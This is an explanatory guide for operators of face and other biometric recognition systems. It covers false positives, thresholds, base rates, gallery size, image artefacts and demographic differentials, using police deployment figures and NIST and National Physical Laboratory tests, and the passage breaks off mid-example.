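# Training operators of recognition systems on false positives, artefacts and confidence scores

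## What does a recognition system report, and how can it be wrong?

A recognition system is software that examines images, recordings or sensor readings and reports that a certain person, object or event is present. Face recognition is the best-known kind. Other systems use fingerprints, irises or voices, and some sort what a camera records into classes, such as a fall, a fight or nothing of interest, without identifying anyone. ISO's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for the field's terms, defines biometric recognition as the automated recognition of individuals from their biological and behavioural characteristics, and adds in a note that a person may assist.

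British police use face recognition in this assisted form, where the software produces an output and a person decides how far to rely on it. An operator is anyone who acts on that output, whether a reviewer who checks it, for instance by comparing two faces on a screen, or an investigator or guard who follows it up. In 2024, live systems scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales, and police used face recognition after the event 252,798 times, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

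### From a face to an alert

Suppose a woman walks past a police camera van. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) splits what happens next into capture, signal processing, comparison and decision. The camera records her in video frames. Software finds the face in the frame, may sharpen it, and checks whether the image is good enough to use. If it isn't, the process stops and no alert can follow, whoever she is. Testers call this a failure to acquire.

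The software extracts features from a usable image and stores them as a template, a mathematical summary of the face. The template omits everything else in the picture. This matters to a reviewer because people can use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*.

The software then compares her template with those in the gallery, the stored set of images. A gallery of sought people is called a watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the best score reaches the threshold the police chose beforehand, the system raises an alert. Otherwise, nothing appears on the officers' screens.

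The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes what one live system reports. Corsight's software groups consecutive frames of a person walking past the camera into a single "appearance" and keeps only the best match: the face from the video, the watchlist image, the identity attached to that image, and the score. An alert therefore contains one pair of faces and leaves out any lower-scoring matches.

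The score is a number on the system's own scale, not the probability that two pictures show the same person. The laboratory tested Corsight at thresholds between 35 and 70. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a public log of live deployments by London's Metropolitan Police, lists a minimum setting of 0.64, and moving the decimal point does not convert one scale to the other.

### Types of system and their operators

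Verification compares one new image with one stored image, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. Often no operator is involved. At a border or security checkpoint, for example, an operator may review the algorithm's decision about a single pair of faces. Edakoth and colleagues observe that many organisations give this job to staff with no formal training in comparing faces.

The case of the woman and the van is an example of a live watchlist search. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used these searches as of March 2026, according to POST. The operator is a police officer near the camera who receives the two images, decides whether they match, and then decides whether to approach the person. The same officer may therefore review the result and follow it up within one encounter.

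Retrospective search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, taken from CCTV, a doorbell or a phone. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes the sequence. The system searches the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, and returns a candidate list of the most similar images. A trained reviewer picks out a match or finds none. An investigating officer then makes further checks and weighs the other evidence. South Wales and Gwent officers also use a phone app to run a similar search on the spot when someone cannot or will not give a name. In that case, the same officer takes the photo, reviews the results and investigates.

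Unlike an alert, a candidate list can come back however low the scores are, because some searches always return a fixed number of candidates. NIST (2021), the US standards institute whose face recognition tests vendors and governments treat as a reference, calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and one with a threshold above zero "identification". If the suspect isn't in the gallery, an investigation search still returns a list, and every face on it is the wrong one. Getting a list is therefore no evidence that the suspect is in the gallery.

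Detectors of events or behaviour use a classifier to score each stretch of video for, say, "fight" or "weapon", and raise an alert when the score is above a threshold. They have no gallery and no particular person to find. The operator is typically a guard or a control-room worker who looks at the footage and decides whether to send someone. Much of what follows also applies to these detectors, because ISO defines the trade-off between false positives and false negatives for any system that sorts things into two classes by a threshold. Counting cases is harder, though. When a system is looking for a particular person, each passer-by is one case, but when a camera watches an empty corridor all night, there is no obvious number of occasions on which it might have raised a false alert.

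### How testers count errors

A recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert or match for a person or event that is not the one sought, and a false negative is a failure to flag one that is. Error rates divide the number of these errors by different totals, which causes most of the confusion about them.

For single comparisons, testers run the software on many pairs of images and, as NIST explains, split the results into same-person and different-person scores. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. In NIST's example, a reasonable setting for a phone might let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and shut the owner out once in 100,000.

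A search involves many comparisons, so it needs its own error rates. ISO defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right entry. The true positive identification rate, or detection rate, is one minus the false negative identification rate. (The first printing of the 2021 standard mistakenly used the false positive identification rate in this formula, and ISO issued a corrected version in September 2024.) ISO warns that the false positive identification rate is meaningless for a search that always returns a fixed number of candidates.

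NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* connects the two levels. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, a person who is not in the gallery escapes a false positive only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. Writing FMR for the false match rate and FPIR for the false positive identification rate:

$FPIR = 1 - (1 - FMR)^N$

When the false match rate is far smaller than 1/N, this is close to N times the false match rate. At a false match rate of one in a million, about 0.18% of searches against 1,800 images return a false match, and about 1.8% of searches against 18,000 images do. A threshold strict enough for a passport gate can therefore be much too loose for a large gallery. The formula holds for most search algorithms, but NIST cautions that a significant minority work differently, and some of these keep the false positive rate constant as the gallery grows.

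### A worked example, and the threshold trade-off

The National Physical Laboratory's test illustrates the rates with real counts. In the summer of 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past the cameras among the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, for a total of 3,988 passes. The laboratory later ran the recorded video through Corsight's software twice. In one run, the gallery held the participants' own photographs along with some 180,000 police custody images, so every pass should have produced an alert. In the other, it held only the custody images, so any alert for a participant was false.

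| Threshold | Detected (of 3,988 passes by people in the gallery) | Missed | False alerts (of 3,988 passes by people not in the gallery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3,741 | 247 | 48 |
| 50 | 3,657 | 331 | 21 |
| 55 | 3,561 | 427 | 7 |
| 60 | 3,458 | 530 | 2 |
| 63 | 3,314 | 674 | 0 |

The false alert figures are the laboratory's own counts. The figures in the other two columns are calculated from its published detection rates, which are averages over individuals, so they may be off by a few passes.

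Take the row for threshold 55, a setting that some operational deployments have used:

- The false negative identification rate is 427 out of 3,988, or 10.7%.
- The false positive identification rate is 7 out of 3,988, a little under 0.2%.
- The false match rate divides the same seven errors by comparisons instead of passes. With 180,000 images per search there were some 718 million comparisons, which makes it roughly one in 100 million (slightly too low, since the software kept only the best match for each pass).
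- The false non-match rate is at most about 10.7%. Each walker had one photograph in the gallery, but the 427 misses can include passes in which the software never registered a face, and those involve no comparison.
- Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 3,561 out of 3,568, or 99.8%.

That last figure results from the test design. People in the gallery made half of all passes in the combined runs. On a street, hardly anyone who passes is in the gallery, so the same error rates give a lower precision.

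Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 cuts false alerts from 48 to none but increases misses from 247 to 674. Same-person and different-person scores overlap, so a higher threshold excludes more strangers but also more of the people sought. On Corsight's scale, each 3.5-point increase in the threshold roughly halves the false positive identification rate. No threshold change can reduce both kinds of error at once. That takes a better algorithm or better pictures, to separate the two sets of scores further.

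Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each error. In NIST's example of iris recognition at a locked door, a false positive admits an intruder and a false negative shuts out someone with a right to enter. On the street, a false positive may lead an officer to stop the wrong person, and a false negative lets a wanted person walk by. Under the government's guide, the police force using the system decides how to balance the two errors. Operators need to know the balance the force has chosen to know which error to expect more often.

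The zero false alerts in the bottom row are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with about 7 people in 1,000 setting off at least one over a similar series of walks. Someone who resembles a face in the gallery tends to set off the system repeatedly, so the test is closer to 401 independent trials, one per person, than to 3,988. The seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people, and the 48 at threshold 45 came from 27.

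A false positive rate is close to useless unless it is quoted with its gallery size as well as its threshold. Operational watchlists are much smaller than 180,000, so the laboratory reduces its rates in proportion and expects one false alert in 5,700 passes for a watchlist of 18,000 at threshold 55. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the false positive rate grows in proportion to gallery size. NIST reports that this is true of most algorithms but not all.

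### The same errors, different denominators

Police statistics often show precision and the false positive rate side by side. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. Both figures are based on the same ten false alerts. Those ten were about 0.5% of all alerts, which is the figure an officer looking at an alert needs. They were 0.0003% of the faces scanned, which numbered more than three million according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

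A trial by the British Transport Police shows how far the false positive rate and precision can diverge. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that the system scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. The false positive rate was about one in 330,000, which sounds excellent, but precision was zero because the only alert was wrong.

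Neither number includes the people the system missed. The Metropolitan Police log has columns for alerts and for faces seen. At Ilford on 6 January 2026, it recorded 12 alerts, all true, among an estimated 18,285 faces. It has no column for people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, and could hardly have one, since nobody on the spot would know about them. The National Physical Laboratory could count misses only because it knew who was walking past.

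The terminology adds to the confusion. A "false acceptance" is the same as a false match at a door, but not in every setting. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* gives the example of someone who wants to register and truthfully claims not to be in the database yet. In that case, a false match leads to a rejection. People in the field have also used "match" both for two images that come from the same person (the standard term is "mated") and for the system's decision that they do.

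### The operator's part

A reviewer who compares two faces can also make two kinds of error, and psychologists describe the reviewer's performance with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the reviewer tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion, c, measures how readily the reviewer answers "same", and corresponds to the machine's threshold. Someone who answered "same" every time would never miss a match but would have zero sensitivity. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, 801 untrained volunteers correctly answered "same" for 67% of same-person pairs, and wrongly did so for 8.5% of the different-person pairs in the easiest of three groups of algorithm errors. These percentages correspond to positions of 0.44 and −1.37 on a normal curve. The difference between the positions is d', about 1.81. The negative of their average is c, about 0.46,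 which is above zero because these volunteers leaned towards "different".

In practice, the system has usually produced a result before the operator judges a pair, and the operator must decide whether to accept it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Correct result stands | Under-reliance: the operator overrides a correct result |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance: the error goes through | Operator catches the error |

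Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made the human-machine team perform worse by overriding accurate decisions and letting errors through, especially when the images were poor. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without weighing other evidence, leads to over-reliance. An operator who has seen a few false alerts may well start to rely on the system too little.

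The table fits an alert better than a candidate list. The system can correctly include the suspect in a list, for example at rank four, and the reviewer can still wrongly pick the man at rank one. The table also doesn't cover cases where the system wrongly reports nothing, because the operator then has nothing to accept or reject.

An operator's accuracy rate does not show which cell they are in. An officer who accepted all 2,077 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts without looking at the pictures would have been right 99.5% of the time and caught none of the ten errors.

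## How many of the alerts are false?

The Metropolitan Police's 99.5% figure covers alerts that officers have already dealt with on particular London streets. The share of correct alerts may be quite different at the next location, even with the same software and settings, because it depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past.

### Working out precision

Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of listed people and raises a false alert for one in every 10,000 others. It will flag nine of the ten listed people and about five of the other 49,990. Officers get about 14 alerts, nine of them correct, so precision is 9/14, or 64%.

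If only one listed person comes by, the system still flags about five strangers, but the expected number of true alerts drops to 0.9, and precision falls to 0.9/5.9, or about 15%.

| Listed people among 50,000 | True alerts expected | False alerts expected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Write p for the base rate (the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist), D for the detection rate and F for the false positive identification rate. Then:

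$precision = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. The numerator is the share of passers-by who set off a true alert, and the denominator adds the share who set off a false one. In the ten-person example, p is 0.0002, D is 0.9 and F is 0.0001.

The ratio of D to F measures how strong an alert is as evidence. Here it is 9,000, so the system is 9,000 times as likely to flag a listed person as it is to flag a stranger. That is strong evidence, but strangers outnumber listed people by about 5,000 to one, so the odds that an alert is correct are only about 1.8 to 1. This crowd would have to include about six listed people for at least half the alerts to be correct.

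Raising the detection rate barely improves precision. With one listed person in the crowd, raising detection from 90% to 99% increases precision from 15% to about 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth increases it to 64%. An officer who knows only that a system "finds 99% of wanted people" can therefore tell very little about whether an alert is correct.

The formula is also useful for checking rates that sound reassuring. According to the National Physical Laboratory, British police guidance suggests a false positive identification rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the example street produces 50 false alerts and nine true ones, a precision of 15%. IT Brief Australia reports that the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia used the same rate to warn that 100,000 people passing through a transport hub would set off 100 false alarms. The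 arithmetic is right, but police forces report rates far below 1 in 1,000.

Laboratory results need the same care. Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, psychologists whose article the University of Reading republished, note that the 16 leading algorithms in NIST's tests miss fewer than 1% of the people sought when the false positive rate is held at 0.3%. On the example street, that rate would produce 150 false alerts and a precision of about 6%. Fixing the false positive rate lets researchers compare how often different algorithms miss people, but a police force can choose a much stricter threshold.

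Base rates vary a good deal between deployments. According to the Metropolitan Police log, a deployment at Oxford Circus on 12 February 2026 scanned an estimated 41,000 faces and produced nine alerts. One in Brixton two weeks later scanned 41,202 faces against a watchlist of nearly the same size and produced 25. None of the 34 alerts turned out to be false. But if the system mistakes strangers for listed people equally often in both places, an alert at Oxford Circus is nearly three times as likely to be false as one in Brixton.

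### How gallery size multiplies errors

Every extra image in the gallery is another chance of a false match. NIST's formula, $1-(1-f)^N$ for a false match rate f and a gallery of N images, shows how quickly those chances add up. With f at one in a million:

| Images in gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Expected number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
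| 16.5 million | over 99.9999% | 16.5 |

The last row uses the size of the UK's Police National Database. An error rate that is negligible for a list of 1,000 makes a false match practically certain in a database that large. To keep false positives to one search in 1,000, the software would need a false match rate of about one in 16.5 billion. With a threshold that strict, it would miss more of the people who are in the database.

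Live watchlists are much shorter. Most in the Metropolitan Police log for 2026 have between 17,000 and 19,000 entries. The National Physical Laboratory estimates that Corsight's software at threshold 55 gives one false alert in 5,700 passes with a list of 18,000. With a list of 1,800, the estimate becomes one in 57,000. On the example street, the shorter list would reduce false alerts from nine a day to one.

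It is tempting to conclude that alerts from a shorter list are more trustworthy. They aren't, if the police shorten the list at random, because a list a tenth as long also contains a tenth as many people who might walk past. Write q for the chance that any one listed person passes the camera, and n for the number of passers-by. The expected number of true alerts is qND and the expected number of false ones is about nNf. N appears in both, so it cancels:

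$precision \approx \frac{qD}{qD + nf}$

Precision improves when the police remove people from the list who are unlikely to come near the camera, because this raises the average q. With a shorter list, the system also flags fewer strangers, whether or not precision improves.

These estimates assume that each comparison is independent and has the same chance of producing a false match. Real searches depart from that assumption because some faces resemble many others, which is why a small minority of participants set off all the false alerts in the National Physical Laboratory's test. The gallery in that test also held 180,000 custody images of only about 116,000 individuals, and a stranger who looks like someone with several photographs in the gallery will probably match several of them.

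The expected number of false matches, N times f, is the same with or without independence, but their distribution across people changes. If half the population had a false match rate of two in a million and the other half had a rate of zero, the average would still be one in a million, and the formula would predict a false match in 63% of searches against a million images. The actual figure would be 43%, because people in the first half would face an 86% chance in each search and everyone else would face none. So the formula tends to overstate how many people a system wrongly flags and to understate how often it flags the same people.

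### Searches that always return someone

A retrospective search with no threshold ranks every record by score and shows the top of the list, so it always returns candidates, even when the database contains no true match.

Gallery size has a different effect here because the number of candidates is fixed. The closest stranger among 16.5 million records will usually look more like the suspect than the closest among 1,000, so a reviewer who searches a national database should expect the wrong candidates to closely resemble the suspect.

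How often the top candidate is the right person is more informative than the precision of the whole list, because if a search returns 20 different people, at least 19 are wrong even when it works perfectly. To calculate this figure, multiply the share of suspects who are in the gallery by how often the software ranks those suspects first.

Published accuracy figures generally measure only how often a system finds people who are in its database. Ritchie and Gray write, based on the National Physical Laboratory's data, that the system police use to search their databases returns the correct identity in 99% of cases. The laboratory's detection rate counts only searches for people who have an image in the database. If the 99% is that rate, and half of all suspects are in the database, then the top candidate is the right person in at most 49.5% of searches.

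The share of suspects who are in the database is hard to measure, because a failed search looks much the same whether the suspect was absent or the reviewer overlooked him. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, cites a Home Office figure of more than 25,000 searches of the Police National Database a month. If only a tenth of those searches were for people with no record in it, reviewers would receive more than 2,500 lists a month that contained only wrong faces.

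### False alerts per face and per alert

Live systems provide real counts for this arithmetic, but the percentages that police publish are usually not the ones an operator needs. *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Western Australia Police Force's page on its 2026 trial, reports 100 deployments between 22 June and 31 October. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force divides those nine errors by the number of faces scanned to get an error rate of 0.00065%, which it cites as a sign of high accuracy. An operator needs to know the share of alerts that are incorrect, which is 3.1%, or about one in 32.

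Earlier figures from the trial are still in circulation. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the police count after three months as eight incorrect alerts out of 209, from 905,117 faces. That is 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts. The remaining weeks added 83 alerts and only one error. The two sets of figures are consistent, and the difference between them mostly reflects how much a percentage based on eight or nine errors can move. If alerts are independent, nine errors in 292 alerts are compatible with a long-run false share of about 1.4% to 5.8%.

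In London, 17 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,878 alerts from 6 January to 16 October 2026 were false. That is 0.6% of alerts and 0.0004% of the roughly 4.65 million faces scanned. These latest figures come from adding up the deployment log, because the force has not yet published an annual report for 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

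The 0.6% depends on how the force classifies its alerts. About 50 of the 2,878 alerts are in a column headed "True Alerts Unconfirmed", presumably because nobody established who the person was. If all of them were false, the false share would be 2.3%. A dozen or so other alerts are in the totals but in neither the true nor the false columns. The alerts of uncertain status therefore outnumber the known false ones, though this doesn't make the record bad.

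The percentages diverged widely in two other deployments. The British Transport Police trial at London stations had produced a single false alert when Big Brother Watch reported on it, and it ended with no further alerts after scanning more than 500,000 faces over 18 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. In 2025 New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner published an inquiry into a trial by the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island, which ran face recognition in 25 stores to spot people whom staff had banned or reported. The cameras scanned about 226 million faces, counting regular shoppers again on each visit, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches, leaving 534 unconfirmed.

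| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia Police Force, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, January–October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, February–July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |
| Foodstuffs North Island, 2024 | about 226 million | 1,742 | 534 unconfirmed | 0.0002% | 31% |

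The supermarket row is only a rough guide, because an unconfirmed alert may have been correct and staff can confirm a wrong match. Even so, the figures per face differ by a factor of about three, while the figures per alert range from 0.6% to 100%. The station trial did better than the one in Western Australia on the per-face measure, which police forces like to publish, but a camera that never raised an alert would get a perfect score on that measure.

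Both of those trials used the same algorithm, NEC's NeoFace M40, so the software alone can't explain the difference in precision. Western Australia had one correct alert for every 4,900 faces or so. At that rate, the London station cameras would have produced about 100 correct alerts, but they produced none. Perhaps hardly anyone on the transport police's watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the system missed the people who did. Neither force's published totals include people missed, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

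The odds of an alert being false were about five times as high in Perth, Western Australia, as in London. The false positive rate per face was about 1.8 times as high in Perth, a difference that could easily be chance with so few errors. Correct alerts per face were three times as common in London, and multiplying these two ratios gives roughly the fivefold gap. Most of the gap therefore comes from how often the cameras found someone on the list, which depends on the streets and the watchlists as well as on the software.

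The same thing happens within the Western Australian trial. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the system scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,200 elsewhere. At the trial's average error rate, one or two of the 15 alerts at the show would have been false. An officer there should have been roughly three times as doubtful about each alert as colleagues elsewhere.

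A "false alert rate" can be a share of alerts or a share of faces, and the label does not reliably show which. South West Londoner uses a share of alerts when it reports that the Metropolitan Police's "rate of false alerts" fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The "False Alert Rate" column in the force's own log gives a share of faces. The entry for Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August 2026, where one alert in six was wrong, is 0.028%. The entry for Uxbridge on 1 October is 0.00008%, although one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%. Someone seems to have typed in the fraction and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100.

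Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the 0.00065% a "false match rate", but ISO uses that term for a different measure, the number of false matches divided by the number of comparisons. The ISO rate can be estimated for London because the log there gives watchlist sizes. Comparing about 4.65 million faces with some 18,000 images each makes over 80 billion comparisons, and 17 errors in that many is a rate of about one in five billion. A reader who mistook that rate for the chance that an alert is wrong would underestimate the chance by a factor of about 30 million.

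Sometimes published figures lack the denominator an officer needs to calculate precision. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a statement on a court ruling in the force's favour, gives the number of false alerts in a year (12, from more than three million faces) but not the total number of alerts.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects to calculating the Western Australian trial's error rate by dividing errors by the number of faces, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). He wants to wait until the 122 people arrested have been to court, and argues that if half of them are not convicted, the error rate will be 50%. He has a point about the faces, but convictions don't measure whether the system recognised people correctly. A court can acquit someone the system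 identified correctly, and a conviction doesn't show that the other 170 alerts were right.

Police commissioner Col Blanch answered that none of the nine incorrect alerts led to an arrest, and that each ended in a conversation and some questions. The BBC reports that officers in London did not stop four of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025. The number of people wrongly stopped can therefore differ from the number of false alerts, and Eurasia Review's article sensibly recommends that police publish both, along with false alerts as a share of scans and as a share of all alerts. For an officer deciding whether to approach someone, the share of alerts that are false is the figure to start with, preferably from past deployments at similar locations with similar watchlists.

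## What makes face and other biometric systems err?

Errors enter at every stage between the camera and the stored record, and an operator can see only some of their causes on the screen. An alert that matches a sharp frontal picture to last month's custody photograph is much more likely to be right than one from the same camera on the same day that matches a dark, blurred picture to a photograph from 2009.

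### Poor pictures

*Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), describes a "capture envelope" within which the software works. Pose, lighting, expression, blur, low resolution, compression and anything that covers the face can push a picture outside it. One version allows the head to tilt sideways by no more than 8 degrees and to turn or nod by no more than 5, limits that pictures from street cameras rarely meet.

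Pictures taken outside the conditions a system is designed for usually cause false negatives. Developers train the software on large sets of labelled photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and different templates for pictures of different people. A blurred or badly lit picture lacks some of the detail that distinguishes its subject, so its template is less like the subject's template in the gallery and the true-match score drops. The template seldom becomes more like that of any particular stranger, so scores against strangers mostly stay low. If the system has a threshold and no score reaches it, no alert appears.

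The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best system at matching one police mugshot to another missed about one true match in 500. When the same system matched pictures from a self-service kiosk to visa photographs, it missed about one in 30. Surveillance footage is usually worse than a kiosk picture.

Bad photography affects some people more than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites weak lighting, which underexposes dark skin, and fixed-height cameras, which photograph very tall or very short people at an angle. Both cause misses, which staff can often prevent by adding a lamp or moving the camera.

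In a retrospective search without a threshold, a poor picture can lower the suspect's own score, so that he slips down the candidate list or off it and strangers take the top places. The reviewer gets no warning. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search on a grainy picture of a violent attacker's hooded, partly hidden face returned him as a possible match. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police arrested him without corroborating evidence.

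Poor image quality can also raise similarity scores between different people, and very small faces are the clearest case. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a picture of somebody else. Software stretches each face to a standard size before it makes a template, so a tiny face becomes a smooth blur unlike the pictures in the training set. The templates of different tiny faces are probably similar because so little detail remains to tell them apart. Misses and false matches also both increase as a face turns away from the camera. NIST adds that reflections and glasses can in principle cause false matches too, but only with particular algorithms.

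A high score on a tiny face is weak evidence, even if it is above the threshold. Grother advises keeping such images out of the software. Operators should check the size of the face in the original file, because an alert screen may enlarge it.

Judging image quality by eye has limits, though. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search it with other pictures of himself. Pictures in full profile, in shadow, or with his head tipped by 55 degrees returned the portrait as the top candidate with a high score. A few harder pictures failed, and for one of them the portrait was not among the top 50 candidates. A test on one man's photos doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that software can correctly match a picture in which a reviewer can barely make out a face. The reviewer then cannot confirm the match from the images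 and should record it as unconfirmed.

Older software fails on much easier pictures. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. On one of the 2014 algorithms, 48% of comparisons between photographs of different people would have scored at least as high as the two Lennon photographs. An operator needs to know which version is running, because a supplier's current test results may be for a different one.

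### Covered faces, crowded frames and altered images

A mask, a hood or sunglasses leave fewer features to compare. This usually lowers the true-match score, but it can also make similar people harder to tell apart. Apple warns that false matches on its phones are more likely for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, and that a mask makes them more likely still (quoted in Grother). A reviewer should note how much of the face is visible and look for another frame that shows more.

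Compression shrinks a file by throwing away fine detail. Heavy compression leaves blocks and smeared edges that can look like scars or creases. CCTV recorders compress their footage, and messaging apps often compress it again. The reviewer should ask for the original recording and check whether any such mark stays in the same place on the face from frame to frame.

If a frame contains several faces, the software has to find and crop each one before it can search. Someone who submits a group photograph may search for a bystander by mistake, and the system may then return a good match for the wrong person. The operator can avoid this by checking which face the software has outlined. The same mistake during enrolment stores a bystander's face under another person's name.

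An officer who photographs a monitor with a phone adds glare, wavy bands and often a slanted view that changes the proportions of the face. These artefacts mostly cause missed matches. Exporting the original file avoids these artefacts.

Edited search images are harder to judge. Cropping and modest brightening don't change the shape of the face, but opening closed eyes, filling in a hidden jaw or sharpening a blur with generative software adds features that did not come from the suspect, so the similarity score partly measures the editor's guess. Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) ask whether the lack of common practices on image alteration makes it harder to know how accurate police searches are, in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a study from the research organisation RAND. It presumably does, since a test on unedited photographs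 can't measure the effect of edits that differ between police forces.

Some manipulation leaves visible traces. A US Department of Homeland Security checklist, which Grother reproduces, includes blur in the face but not elsewhere, a change of skin tone near the edge of the face, doubled chins or eyebrows, and changes in lighting. The absence of these signs is weak evidence that an image is genuine, because good fakes don't have them. A reviewer should search with the original image first and label every edited copy. The investigator needs to know if only an edited copy produces a candidate.

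### Relatives and lookalikes

NIST attributes most false positives to anatomical similarity between two faces, which causes errors even in pristine images. Better cameras would therefore not eliminate false positives.

Identical twins are the extreme case of similar faces. According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin, and another 2.4% have a fraternal twin. Identical twins can score above a strict threshold, and a threshold high enough to exclude them would also exclude many true matches. Grother suggests that people may do better than software at telling twins and siblings apart if the images are good enough. Reviewers can rule someone out by finding a small feature, such as a mole, that appears on only one of the faces. They should also check the records for a sibling of about the right age.

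Unrelated lookalikes become a problem as the gallery grows. The National Physical Laboratory found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points on Corsight's scale halves the false positive identification rate. This implies that a gallery ten times as large needs a threshold about 12 points higher to keep the rate the same, because the best-scoring stranger in it tends to score about 12 points more.

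In a large search, a reviewer's agreement that the two faces look alike is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance. A witness who picks the same face from a line-up may also be responding to the resemblance, which Peterson and colleagues raise as a possible cause of mistaken identifications. An investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records or a receipt that puts the candidate in another town.

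### Why false positives differ between groups

Many algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs of strangers from another. A system usually applies one threshold to everyone, so the group with the higher scores has more false positives. A false positive differential is the ratio between two groups' false positive rates at the same threshold. The group with more false positives may have fewer misses, because its true-match scores can be higher too.

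In 2019, NIST announced that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. According to Grother's summary, false match rates were higher in women, in East Asian and African people, and in the old and the very young. Some Chinese algorithms, however, have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data accounts for at least part of the difference.

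Newer software still shows large differentials. The verification figures below are from the Federation of American Scientists' summary of NIST's results as of March 2025. The search figures are examples from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), updated in December 2025.

| Algorithm | Groups compared | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading verification algorithm | West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35–50 | 358 |
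| Ten leading verification algorithms, average | West Africans and Eastern Europeans | about 23 |
| Ten leading verification algorithms, average | Women and men | about 4.6 |
| Ten leading verification algorithms, average | People over 65 and people aged 20–35 | about 2.9 |
| Search algorithm with a large differential | East Asian women and Eastern European women | about 200 |
| Search algorithm with a small differential | Any other group and Eastern European women | no more than 3 |

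The leading verification algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among the Eastern European men and one in 50 among the older West African women. An algorithm can therefore have the highest overall accuracy and still have very unequal false positive rates between groups, so a buyer has to check both.

For the search tests, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women outside the gallery returned a false match. The algorithm whose rate was 200 times as high for East Asian women would have returned a false match in about 40% of searches for East Asian women who weren't in the gallery.

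The gallery's makeup explains part of this gap. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, and false matches occur mostly within a group, so searches for East Asian women had more chances to produce one. Dividing by group size reduces the ratio from 200 to about 60. The same adjustment raises the ratio for West African women. In one NIST example, their false positive identification rate was 19 times that of Eastern European women, but the gallery held only 10,675 West African women, so the adjusted ratio is about 50.

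A simplified example from NIST shows how the two factors combine. Suppose a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. The expected number of false matches is the number of searches times the number of gallery entries in the same group times the false match rate:

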